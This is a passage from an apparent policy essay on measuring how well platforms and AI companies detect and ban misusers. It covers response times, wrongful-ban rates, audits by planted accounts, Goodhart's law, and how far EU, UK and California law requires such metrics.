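If a misuser would do steady harm for *T* days and the company stops them after *t* days, it prevents 1 − *t*/*T* of the harm. A company that acts on day 45 of a 60-day fraud prevents a quarter of the losses. At that speed, stopping measure B's 800 misusers would prevent only as much harm as stopping 200 on the first day. Harm usually isn't steady, so a better metric would be the losses after the ban date that the company can reasonably claim to have prevented, estimated much as researchers predicted how far removed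 Facebook posts would have spread.

Response time must be measured from the first violation. A company that measures from when its own software detects the violation can report a response time of minutes for a fraud that had run for months. Planted accounts solve this problem because the auditor knows when each account's violations began.

Banning an account may also leave the content or activity it produced in place. VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts in the 2025 experiment, but 70% of the fake engagement on the posts remained after four weeks. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. For AI companies, the equivalent is a phishing site that stays online after its author loses access to the chatbot.

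The metrics should also include wrongful bans. Suppose a filter flags 80% of serious misusers and 1% of everyone else. If one account in 100 belongs to a serious misuser, 45% of the flagged accounts do. If it is one in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts do, and a service with 100 million users would wrongly flag about a million people. *SITO* makes the same calculation for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which are probably far higher than the share of serious criminals among a popular chatbot's users.

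A and B can be compared by how many people each wrongly bans for every serious misuser it stops. If only 1% of A's other bans were mistakes, A would wrongly ban about 10,000 people to stop 8 serious misusers, or 1,250 for each. B banned 1,000 people who were not serious misusers, which is 1.25 for each one it stopped, even if all 1,000 were innocent. Companies could estimate the share of mistaken bans by rechecking a random sample, as Meta does with removals.

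### Tests of motive

Outsiders can get some evidence about motive without relying on leaks. One test is whether a company would keep a measure if nobody could see it. Outsiders can approximate this by comparing enforcement in places they watch with enforcement in places they don't. For example, they could plant the same violations in a public chatbot and in the service for software developers. A gap like the one between Grok's public posts and its chatbot can have an innocent cause, so the company should have to explain it.

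Another test is whether a company that knows roughly how many misusers each measure stops per dollar moves money toward the measures where extra spending achieves most. An auditor with access to budgets would ask, for example, why Meta disbanded its anti-fraud team for Chinese advertisers. Such a decision can be justified if the team had already done the easy work and the next dollar would have achieved little.

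A company can also say in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise, it could see the result and then choose a threshold that it has passed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows standards under which an organization sets its criteria for success and acceptable risk before it analyzes the risk or chooses how to reduce it. For example, an AI company might announce that it will replace a filter if the filter catches fewer than 20% of planted accounts. The test needs enough planted accounts to be reliable. A filter that catches 30% on average would fail by chance 11% of the time with 20 planted accounts, but less than 1% of the time with 100.

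A cynical company could pass all three tests because it expects an audit. Its customers would still be better protected.

### Goodhart's law, secrecy and audits

Any of these metrics will become weaker evidence once companies have to meet targets for it (Goodhart's law). Meta's cleaned searches in Japan are a clear example. The best protection is to publish metrics that are hard to game at the same time. A company can raise its detection rate by banning everybody suspicious, but its wrongful bans will then rise. It can cut its return rate by not looking for returners, but planted returners will expose that. Auditors can also vary their scripts so that the company can't be sure which accounts are theirs.

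Measuring enforcement requires some secrecy, and so do real investigations. Criminals read what companies publish about detection. One scam network that OpenAI banned either asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes or removed them by hand, after months of online discussion about em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Companies have good reason to hide their detection signals, the scripts of planted accounts, open investigations and the identities of users and victims.

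The public needs to know the overall rate, its margin of error, the number of trials and the definition of a violation. Dobi and Manickavasagam did nearly the reverse, publishing Pinterest's sampling method in detail but keeping the prevalence of sensitive violations confidential. A very low rate could attract criminals to a particular service, so the auditor could publish it after a delay, as with airport tests.

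The auditor should choose the accounts, label the results and decide when to publish. EY did none of this when it audited Meta and only checked the calculation. An auditor that the company hires and can replace also has a financial reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the audit. Companies will also have to respond to the results. Of the seven platforms in the fake engagement experiment, only TikTok, which removed the smallest share of accounts, engaged directly with the findings.

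### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring these metrics but still falls well short. Standard reports under the Digital Services Act must cover removals, the accuracy of automated moderation, and account terminations, according to the European Commission (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) also lists suspensions of repeat offenders in its contents.

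Accuracy figures for automated decisions can reveal wrongful removals, but they don't have to cover violations the software missed. The figures on repeat offenders leave out anyone who returns undetected under a new name, so they don't show what share of offenders return. The rules don't require companies to report the share who switch to a rival.

The British regulator Ofcom (2026) found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 use at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13, including YouTube and TikTok. No company with that minimum convinced Ofcom that it was enforcing the rule effectively. The share of children under 13 who use these services is a good outcome metric because it doesn't depend on companies' own counts of the underage accounts they removed. But Ofcom told the government that it would need a clearer basis in online safety law to force companies to enforce their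 age limits.

Rules for AI developers deal more with whether safeguards work, but only safeguards against the most serious dangers. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, and to report on them mainly to the Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards against catastrophic risks are effective. Neither requires developers to publish a detection rate, and both largely exclude ordinary fraud, the misuse with the most countable victims.
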